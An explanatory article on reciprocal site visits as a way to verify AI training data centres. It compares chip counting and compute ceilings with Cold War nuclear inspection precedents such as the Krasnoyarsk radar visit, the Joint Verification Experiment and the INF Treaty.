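# Reciprocal Site Visits as a Way to Verify AI Training Facilities

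## What is a reciprocal site visit, and what would it check at an AI training facility?

A reciprocal site visit is an agreed visit by one party to another's facility, with a comparable visit in return. Nuclear powers have used on-site inspections to check each other's arsenals, and since about 2020 researchers have discussed something similar for the data centres where companies train large AI models. The developers, or the governments behind them, would admit each other's representatives, and each side could check whether what the other has built matches what it has said. As of October 2026 nobody has publicly reported a completed reciprocal visit to an AI training facility, so any description of one has to rely on arms control practice and on proposals.

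A visit along the lines of those plans might go as follows (the numbers are illustrative). Eight people, mostly hardware engineers but including two officials, arrive on an agreed date at a data centre in the host's country. They have already read the host's declaration, a statement of its sites, chips and uses. According to the declaration, the building holds 20,000 AI chips of a named model, each with a serial number, and since January those chips have spent most of their time on one training run and the rest answering customers' queries. The visitors pick cabinets at random, compare the chips' serial numbers with the list and look for signs of tampering. They also see the cooling plant and the power feed. They do not see the AI model, its code or its training data, because the two sides have agreed on managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a host shield sensitive items while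 still answering the inspectors' question. In exchange, the host's own people inspect the visitors' data centre in the same way a month later.

Most of these details come from published work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors catalogue chip identifiers, read the chips' activity logs, check that the site's total computing capacity stays under an agreed limit and examine the hardware for tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would also have them install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave the building. Both papers envisage international inspectors. In the reciprocal version, each party sends its own people, and the parties take turns hosting. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International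 AI Governance*, call the two roles Prover and Verifier, and note that under some agreements a state holds both at once.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that arms control has no outside enforcer, so states generally rely on reciprocity. A state that breaks an agreement can expect the others to break it too. Exchanging site visits matters for the same reason, since a host that refuses visitors can expect its own visitors to be refused. Equal numbers of visits can still give unequal coverage, however. Two visits a year would cover every site of a party with two large data centres, but only a fifth of the sites of a party with ten.

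### Confidence-building and verification

People propose site visits for two purposes, one of which is confidence-building. A confidence-building measure makes intentions or activities easier to read without requiring proof of compliance with a rule. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, traces such measures to the Cold War. It considers their flexibility a strength, since they are often voluntary and the parties can change or discard them more easily than a treaty.

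Verification means gathering evidence good enough to judge whether a party is keeping to a stated claim or rule. Wasil and colleagues want that evidence to come early enough that other states learn of a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and to be reliable enough that it would very probably reveal a violation.

A visit can teach the visitors about a facility without showing whether the host has complied with an agreement. Suppose the host in the example promised not to train any model above a certain size, then broke that promise last spring in the building being visited. Visitors who come in October would see the same cabinets and serial numbers as if the host had kept its word. A visit tests a claim only to the extent that it would go differently if the claim were false, so this one doesn't test the host's promise. The visitors would still learn how large the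 facility is, who runs it, and that the host was willing to let them in, which may be quite useful to a government that has so far worked from satellite pictures.

The same distinction appears in current nuclear diplomacy. Washington and Beijing have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, which Paul Dean, a former US arms-control official, called "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure", according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* noted that a visit would not amount to a treaty or oblige either country to disclose its full arsenal.

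Confidence-building and verification are not sharply separate. Shoker and colleagues treat "observation and verification" as one category of confidence-building measure, and they note that such measures can start small and grow into formal rules. A visit moves towards verification as the host's declaration becomes specific enough to be proved false and the visitors become freer to choose which cabinets to open.

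### Three grades of visit

The least demanding kind of visit is a familiarisation tour. The host sets the date and route, explains what the building does and chooses which questions to answer. It doesn't have to declare anything beforehand. Shoker and colleagues include a similar practice in their historical examples, that of inviting foreign observers to military exercises that another country might otherwise see as a threat. A tour can show that a site is real and roughly how big it is, but it is a poor way to detect anything the host wants to hide.

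When checking a declared site, as in the opening example, visitors look for discrepancies between the host's figures and what they find there. Wasil and colleagues propose repeating these checks periodically, and an agreement could add continuous monitoring between visits by cameras, seals, instruments or resident staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to cover the time between inspections. That rating concerns technical readiness, and a host still has to agree to let the inspectors in.

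A suspect-site inspection is a visit, at the visitor's request, to a site the host has not declared. Wasil and colleagues call these challenge inspections and take the model from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules allow them at short notice when a party suspects a breach. The visitor first needs a reason to suspect a particular site. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors get tips from national intelligence agencies, add their own more limited information and then investigate the site.

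How feasible site visits are for AI today depends on how much the inspection includes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice inspections with technical attestation of the hardware, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring against active deception. The framework's designers judged its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but that judgment covers all of these measures together. A visit at two days' notice needs no new technology, only a host that has agreed to it in advance.

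In all three grades, a visitor sees one site on a particular date. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside assessor with continuing, staff-like access inside an AI company, and can follow how the developer works from day to day.

### What there is to see in a training data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). A server holds several chips, a rack holds several servers, and a large hall holds many rows of racks. Fast network links let thousands of chips work on one problem. The rest of the site supplies electricity and removes heat.

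The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a very large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each chip does part of the work and has to keep exchanging its adjustments with the others, so a large training run needs a lot of network capacity. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. A small group of chips can do this on its own, with little more than text going in and out.

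Training AI models and serving users look much alike to a visitor walking through the facility, since the same chips can do both. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between small groups of chips is a promising approach, because groups with limited outside connections can still serve users efficiently but cannot efficiently join in one large training run.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. To a first approximation:

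training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

If each of the 20,000 chips in the example can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, which Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate training compute of the most powerful systems as of 2024. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would need more than nine months. These figures fit the scope of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), which defines large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of chips for multiple months. Its plans don't cover smaller activity.

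A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers and researchers favour such thresholds partly because, according to Scher and Thiergart, the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. Thresholds are also easier to check than danger itself, because visitors can count chips and the hours they run. Brundage and colleagues observe that a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and that chips consist of physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable", while anyone can easily copy data, code and models. But Baker and colleagues warn that even a robustly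 verified count of operations leaves open whether the limit addresses the danger that people had in mind.

### Four claims a visit might test

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely to be true. A host's declaration contains several such claims, and some are much harder to test than others.

The easiest thing for a visit to check is that the site exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. A visit to a large site therefore mostly confirms what the visitor's government already believed.

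Checking that the site holds the declared chips is harder, but it is still a matter of counting physical objects. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on this immediately if they had access, whereas most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first. Establishing that there are no further chips behind a locked door is harder than finding the 20,000 on the list, and Wasil and colleagues name hidden hardware as one of the obvious ways to defeat an inspection.

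Visitors can't tell by looking at a cabinet whether the host has used the chips as declared, because that depends on past activity. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a party might want to prove, for example, that certain chips run only inference, not training, or that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification tools, so it has a stake in the demand for them. To check such claims, the visitors would have to work from records, and a host can doctor its logs. One remedy is recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check that it yields the recorded result.

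Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on data-centre computations would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. By these two groups' estimates, counting chips could begin now, but finding out what the chips did would require a research programme first.

The hardest claim to verify is that no other site exists. A visit to a known building cannot establish this, and a suspect-site inspection can settle doubts only about the site inspected. Baker and colleagues treat ruling out hidden sites as a separate verification goal from accounting for the use of known data centres, and they include large, dispersed collections of chips in that goal. A hidden site might not need to be enormous. Scher and Thiergart fear that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

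### Where the idea came from

Amodo dates the field of AI verification to the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. One question behind the report was how an AI developer could verify that its competitors follow best practices instead of cutting corners. Reciprocal visits between companies would serve a similar purpose, but the report's ten recommendations do not include visits. The closest is that one or more AI laboratories should estimate in great detail the computing power used for a single project. The report discusses on-site inspections only in an appendix on arms control, as a tool from other fields that might suit computing hardware, and a footnote describes that discussion as exploratory.

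Baker published an early detailed proposal in April 2023. He reviewed the history of nuclear inspection, explained in an appendix how inspectors could verify a state's account of its AI chips, and advised starting with a limited system that could expand once there was political will. Shoker and colleagues published their workshop proceedings that August. The measures they list for AI are crisis hotlines, incident sharing, transparency reports with model and system cards, content provenance and watermarks, joint red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. They do not list visits to AI sites, and they mention on-site monitoring and invited observers only as historical examples.

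In 2024, papers by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart turned the general idea into tasks that an inspector could carry out in a data centre. Later plans expect inspections to take longer to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves trial inspections of data centres to the fifth phase of building an international AI agency and limits them to the largest clusters. It treats them as a long-term goal because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not settle its own model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

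## What have reciprocal visits achieved between rival states?

Most of the evidence comes from the last years of the Cold War. At the start of 1986 neither superpower had a working right to inspect military sites on the other's territory. By the end of 1988 each had inspectors living outside the gates of one of the other's missile plants. In between, private scientists, members of Congress and weapons designers made visits, with rather different results.

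### Private scientists at the Soviet test site

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, citing doubts about verification. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could easily detect large explosions, but experts disagreed about how small a test these instruments could detect. No American instruments were near the Soviet test site to help settle the question.

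The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, offered to put seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which Amramina and Pilipenko describe in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"). The Academy would admit three American stations, and the two sides agreed on matching stations in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a leading Soviet scientist as saying that the aim was to convince sceptics that monitoring devices inside a country could verify a test ban.

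Seismologists from three American universities began setting up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), each station had a borehole 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, with instruments that could register anything from slow ground movements lasting an hour to vibrations of 100 cycles a second. Soviet staff would live at the stations, and visiting Americans would work from a headquarters in the town of Karkaralinsk. Within two weeks the temporary equipment had clearly recorded a moderate earthquake 626 kilometres away. The team had also chosen three sites around the Nevada test site, and that autumn NRDC and the Academy agreed on a computer network to link all six stations.

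According to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed, which it did in February 1987. The visitors could therefore study the area around the test site but could not monitor a nuclear test there.

They could still learn how seismic waves travel through Kazakh rock, which would help in estimating the size of Soviet tests. Seismologists convert the strength of a distant explosion's waves into a yield using a formula drawn from tests of known size, and the right formula depends on the ground. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula for Nevada put it at 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves'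 energy, unlike the rock beneath Alaska and Kazakhstan, so anyone who applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests without correcting it would overestimate them. In September 1987 the American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the test site, partly to study how the waves travelled to the stations.

The project helped calibrate instruments that would keep working after the visitors left. It also set a precedent, because a private group entered a closed military zone that the US government had never entered. The project still needed high-level permission. Hoffman published the Communist Party's formal instruction approving the experiment, which also ordered the propaganda department to make use of it.

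### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let Americans visit a large radar it was building deep inside the country, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States called the radar a clear violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The treaty allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a radar farther inland could help direct a nationwide defence.

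Three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists, including Thomas Cochran of NRDC, spent four hours at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They walked through several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They thought the radar was shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They saw no reinforcement against a nuclear blast, which they would have expected in a radar meant to direct a defence in wartime. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time".

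That conclusion was wrong, although the visitors probably reported accurately what they saw. The radar broke the treaty because of where it stood and which way it faced. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out over about 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Both facts could be established without going inside. The visitors had investigated whether the building could serve as a battle-management radar. The quality of the concrete was relevant to that question, but not to whether the Soviet Union was allowed to build an early-warning radar in the middle of Siberia.

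Experts on both sides already knew what the radar was for. A CIA report of June 1986 correctly identified it as part of the early-warning system, placed inland to save money and be near transport. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty (translation published by the National Security Archive). The hosts nevertheless told the congressmen that it was for tracking satellites.

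The State Department welcomed the visit as a small step towards openness, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from a single visit made while Moscow was seeking publicity. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told the US Secretary of State that construction of the radar would stop for a year. The Secretary replied that only dismantling it would be enough. Two years later Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that the government would take it down. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this explanation dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about bargaining over the radar in November 1987.

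Hoffman credits the policy of opening secret sites with helping bring about the admission. That may be right, but Washington had also made clear that the radar was an obstacle to further agreements, and the two influences are hard to separate. The visit arguably did some good as a confidence-building measure, but as verification it gave false reassurance, which the visitors announced at a press conference.

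The Soviet authorities had other reasons for secrecy besides hiding violations. In February 1987 they refused to let Americans see the laser test site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had portrayed as a threat to satellites. Party staff had warned that visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. When a group did get in, in July 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers of a kind anyone could buy for industrial use, and called the place "sort of a relic". That December, Soviet officials toured an American company's laser facility in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility*, the organisers presented the tour as a demonstration that the two countries could arrange reciprocal inspections of research sites. An AI developer that had fallen behind its rivals might also keep visitors out to hide how far behind it was.

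### Measuring each other's bombs

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 grew out of a dispute about a number. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate had never ratified it, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine trace the accusations largely to the Nevada formula. The US Air Force did correct for the difference in rock, but only by about half as much as the data suggested. (Paine was not a neutral observer. He worked for NRDC by 1993 and had been one of the visitors to Krasnoyarsk.)

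The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, a method that requires access to the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

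Negotiators in Geneva agreed to try the methods on two real explosions, one at each side's test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first, a $25 million test on 17 August 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. For the return test, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, the Soviet Union let American military transport planes fly in a drilling rig so the Americans could drill the hole to their own standard. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, who took part on the American side, recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents.

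CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. American officials said the test was clearly within the limit, and they were probably right, since CORRTEX could easily be off by that much. But the result was awkward for Washington, which had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating. For the Soviet test, Priestley, Walter and colleagues derived a yield of 118 kilotons from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres, in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (1990). Priestley and Walter had belonged to the team that installed the stations in 1986.

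The argument over how much certainty is enough would come up again with any limit on training compute. US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that if a test really is 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates will fall between 75 and 300. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test could therefore be as large as 300 kilotons and look legal. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of looking like 150 or below, and an equal chance of looking like 600 or more. A cheat can't choose which way the error falls. Combining independent methods also narrows the error. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor K, then together they are accurate to within

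F = K^(1/√Z)

so three methods that are each good to a factor of two give a factor of about 1.5.

Sources disagree about what the experiment achieved. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits it with the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible in 1990, and two senior Soviet participants remembered personal contact with the Americans as its main result. Van der Vink and Paine accept that the negotiations changed attitudes and produced new procedures, but they think verification was never the real obstacle. A government that doesn't want a limit can keep asking for better instruments. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test in advance and lets the visitors drill, so it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some in the US government regarded this as a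 virtue, because working on CORRTEX took time away from pursuing a complete test ban.

### Visits by right

All these visits depended on an invitation or a one-off agreement. In September 1986, 35 states in Europe and North America adopted the Stockholm Document, which gave them a standing right to inspect each other's large military exercises. A state that suspected an undeclared exercise could ask to send a team of up to four people. The host could not refuse, and had to answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. American officers first used the right on Soviet territory in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

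The Vienna Document replaced these rules in 1990, and the participating states have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. It kept the limit of three inspections and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and equipment, and short evaluation visits to check the data at particular bases. A host must accept up to fifteen of these visits a year, depending on the size of its forces. The rules still exist but have lost much of their value. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks. In 2023 Russia also stopped supplying its yearly data, so the system no longer covers the forces that Russia's neighbours most want to know about.

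The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. It banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and came into force on 1 June 1988. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors checked these lists on site in the first 60 days. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in that period, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Teams then watched the other side destroy its missiles. Each side could also make 20 surprise visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

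| | US inspectors at Soviet and successor-state sites | Soviet and successor-state inspectors at US sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in the first 60 days | 114 | 31 |
| All inspections, 1988–2001 | 851 | 540 |
| Facilities inspected | 133 | 31 |
| Average inspections per facility | about 6 | about 17 |
| Missiles the host destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |

The totals come from American officials, as reported by the arms-control journal Disarmament Diplomacy. In Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), a Russian general puts the Russian total at 440 inspections. The difference may be inspections by the other Soviet successor states, some of which also had the right to visit American sites. The yearly quotas add up to only 185 surprise visits per side, so at least three-quarters of the American inspections were of other kinds, such as checking the initial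 lists or watching missiles being destroyed, which mostly confirmed what the host had already declared.

The INF Treaty also introduced continuous monitoring at factories. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, at Votkinsk in the Urals and at Magna in Utah, to check vehicles as they left. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and continued to assemble a permitted long-range one, so the Americans had to tell the two missiles apart at the gate. The two sides often quarrelled over procedure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, monitoring at the two plants was a major topic during the first 18 months of the joint commission that the treaty set up to resolve such problems.

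Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. By then there had been no inspections for eighteen years, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence of whether they worked.

### Argentina and Brazil

Like the superpowers, Argentina and Brazil tried reciprocal visits. By the mid-1980s each had developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Both had recently returned to civilian rule. In 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil around the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Sarney received Alfonsín at the Brazilian plant at Aramar. The tours could verify very little about the uranium in either plant, but each president had voluntarily shown the other the site.

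In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors from the other country check the declarations by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and using seals and cameras between visits. Under a December 1991 agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects these facilities and reaches its own conclusions, which reassures countries that might not trust two neighbours to police each other.

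ABACC is perhaps the closest precedent for permanent reciprocal visits to AI facilities, because its inspectors go to working industrial and research sites and look for things that are legal to possess. Argentina and Brazil took about four years to get from the first presidential tour to a standing inspectorate, and they were improving their relations in many other ways during that time.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

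In the visits that worked as verification, inspectors had a narrow question to answer. They looked for physical objects or quantities they could count or measure, and compared what they found with the host's declaration. Both sides had the same rights of access, and their leaders had decided before the inspectors set out that they wanted an agreement. The Krasnoyarsk visit lacked most of these conditions. The hosts made claims about the radar but no formal declaration, and the visitors had no agreed question to answer.

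The usual objection to applying this record to AI is that missiles are easier to count than computation. The usual reply is that computation needs AI chips, which visitors can count. Chips may be easier to track in one respect, because few companies can make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export-control list each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

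The reply is correct, but it covers only part of the problem. The INF Treaty banned the missile itself, so one SS-20 found after the deadline would have proved a violation. AI chips are legal, and usually only certain uses of them would break an agreement. If an agreement limits how many chips each side may have, counting chips works much as counting missiles did. If it limits training compute instead, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better comparison. That treaty allowed nuclear tests up to a certain size, and visitors had to estimate the size of a test from physical evidence, with a known margin of error.

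That comparison is partly encouraging, because the treaty worked reasonably well with imprecise measurements and allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. A compute threshold could include a similar allowance. The two sides could also copy the Joint Verification Experiment by running a training job of known size at each other's data centre and checking the visitors' instruments against the true figure. But a nuclear explosion happens at one place in a fraction of a second and shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres. A training run lasts for weeks or months and gives off no comparable signal, and the host may be able to split it between several sites.

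Declarations seem less of a difficulty. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which must have been at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Visitors can also keep to a narrow question, though this takes discipline. In July 1989 American scientists carried radiation detectors onto a Soviet cruiser to test whether the instruments could detect a nuclear warhead in a missile launcher, and they did not need to know how the warhead worked. Visitors to a data centre could ask a similarly narrow question, such as whether the declared chips are in a particular hall. If they asked whether a company was building something dangerous, which is much closer to what people asked at Krasnoyarsk, they would probably come back with impressions rather than a clear answer.

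Equal access is hard to define. The INF Treaty gave both sides the same rights, yet the Soviet Union and its successors opened more than four times as many facilities as the United States did. Moscow accepted this, perhaps because it had more missiles to destroy and wanted the treaty. A country with most of the world's large data centres might be less willing to accept such an imbalance.

Of the conditions for successful visits, the record most strongly supports political will, which visits cannot be relied on to create. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk and the Soviets accepted, but Washington withdrew the offer after the invasion of Afghanistan, although the technology had not changed. Moscow refused to open Sary Shagan in February 1987 but opened Krasnoyarsk that September, again without a change in technology. Russia stopped cooperating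 under the Vienna Document even though all of its procedures were still in place.

A good record of inspections might partly reflect good relations, because the governments that admit inspectors are those that have already decided to cooperate. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in each of three areas of nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors did, notably the inspections that missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But he counts at most a few attempts at serious violations under the stronger systems, so they have rarely been tested.

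Still, governments began inspections without complete trust. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. He expects willingness to be a problem for AI because governments have so far given AI security a lower priority than nuclear weapons, though he thinks this could change as the risks become more pressing. Money is less likely to be an obstacle. The American inspection agency planned to spend $82.9 million in its first year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Moscow Summit*, and Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

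## What can visitors establish by counting chips and measuring power?

Visitors to a data centre could check its AI chips against a list, much as inspectors under the INF Treaty checked missiles. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of its report by Scher and Thiergart, governments checking an AI agreement would want to know where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Counting helps only with the location of the chips, but at a declared site it can establish that fairly well with little new technology.

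### The declaration and the ceiling it implies

Suppose a host declares a site with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers, eight to a server, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. That is half as many chips as xAI's Colossus data centre, which had 200,000 and was the most powerful AI system identified in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) as of March 2025.

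In an appendix, Baker describes a hypothetical agreement that would require each state to report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. It would also confine chips of data-centre quality to factories, data centres, storage, disposal plants and short trips between them. If visitors found such a chip anywhere else, that would be a violation, whatever the chip was doing. Baker, who does not recommend this system, uses it to show that inspectors could check chip accounts mainly with methods they have already used on nuclear material.

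For the example site, the declaration would give the hall, rack and slot of each server, with eight serial numbers for each, and include a floor plan stating what every room is for. Visitors can then calculate how much computation the site can do by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and time, where utilisation is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40 per cent for large training runs, which gives 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The site would then need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a 90-day run would reach about 3.1 × 10^26.

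Those totals assume a training run that may not have happened. The visitors have counted the chips and can look up their speed, but they have not observed utilisation or the hours of work. Since utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds, the site can have performed at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in that time. It may have performed almost none, or it may have been used the whole time to answer customers' questions. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs needed. The maximum for a big site may therefore be far higher than the number of operations used to train any single model.

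A ceiling is more useful at a small site. A site with fewer than about 3,200 of these chips cannot reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, even if every chip runs constantly at peak speed. A chip count alone would be enough to rule that out, provided the site isn't pooling its work with other sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest sorting facilities this way before looking at them more closely. The example site could reach 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 32 times a 10^26 threshold, so its visitors would also need evidence of what the chips had been doing.

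The two sides must also agree on what counts as an operation. Chips can calculate with more or fewer digits, and an H100, the NVIDIA chip that makes up most of Colossus, works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Pilz and colleagues note that developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and partly to 8-bit. If the example's figure of 10^15 refers to 16-bit arithmetic and the host trains in 8-bit, the true ceiling could be double what the visitors calculated.

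### Going through the building

Baker advises making visits at random times and on short notice. Once the host knows that visitors are coming, it could move undeclared chips out of the building or from one hall to another. Some of the visitors would therefore have to stand at the exits and inspect whatever leaves. He also suggests requiring a site to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them before it can ship them out. Otherwise a host could explain any missing server by claiming it left the day before.

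The visitors begin by walking through the building with the floor plan. Nuclear inspectors call this design information verification, and one of its purposes is to find secret rooms. If the outer walls enclose 20,000 square metres and the rooms on the plan add up to 18,000, the visitors ask to see what occupies the rest. They also look into offices and storerooms, and Baker's proposal would let them bring equipment that can detect chips in rooms that are supposed to have none.

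Next, the visitors count the servers. At four servers to a rack, the site has 3,125 racks, and one person spending ten seconds on each rack would finish in about nine hours. The count should match the declared total, but it can't show whether the servers contain the declared chips, so the visitors also have to open some servers.

The visitors need to choose those servers in two ways. In what Baker calls a diversion detection inspection, they pick entries at random from the host's list and ask to see the corresponding chips. This can reveal that a declared chip is missing, but not that there are extra chips, because those aren't on the list. To find extra chips among the declared ones, the visitors have to pick racks on the floor and look up their serial numbers on the list.

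The host might suspect that its visitors are using "random" choices to inspect particular machines. To rule this out, each side could write down a secret number and the sum could seed an agreed random-number program, so that neither side could steer the choice alone. The visitors should also disclose their choices a few at a time, since a host that learned them all at once would have time to fill any gaps before the visitors checked.

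The host's technician slides out each chosen server, and the visitors compare the serial numbers with the declaration. Wasil and colleagues propose that the visitors confirm that the chips are an approved model and look for signs of tampering. They cite a precedent in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year to confirm, for example, the number of warheads on a missile.

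Scher and Thiergart rate both a register of chips and a physical count of them as highly feasible in less than a year, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. Their time estimates assume political commitment on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The rating for counting still seems sound, because visitors need little more than a list of the chips and permission to enter.

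### Genuine chips and seals

Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. A host could put the right numbers on obsolete or broken chips and use the real chips elsewhere.

A better test uses a secret key stored inside each chip. The visitor supplies a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the visitor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public record. An earlier signature won't work because the number is new each time. The server should be off the network during the test, or a chip in another building could supply the signature.

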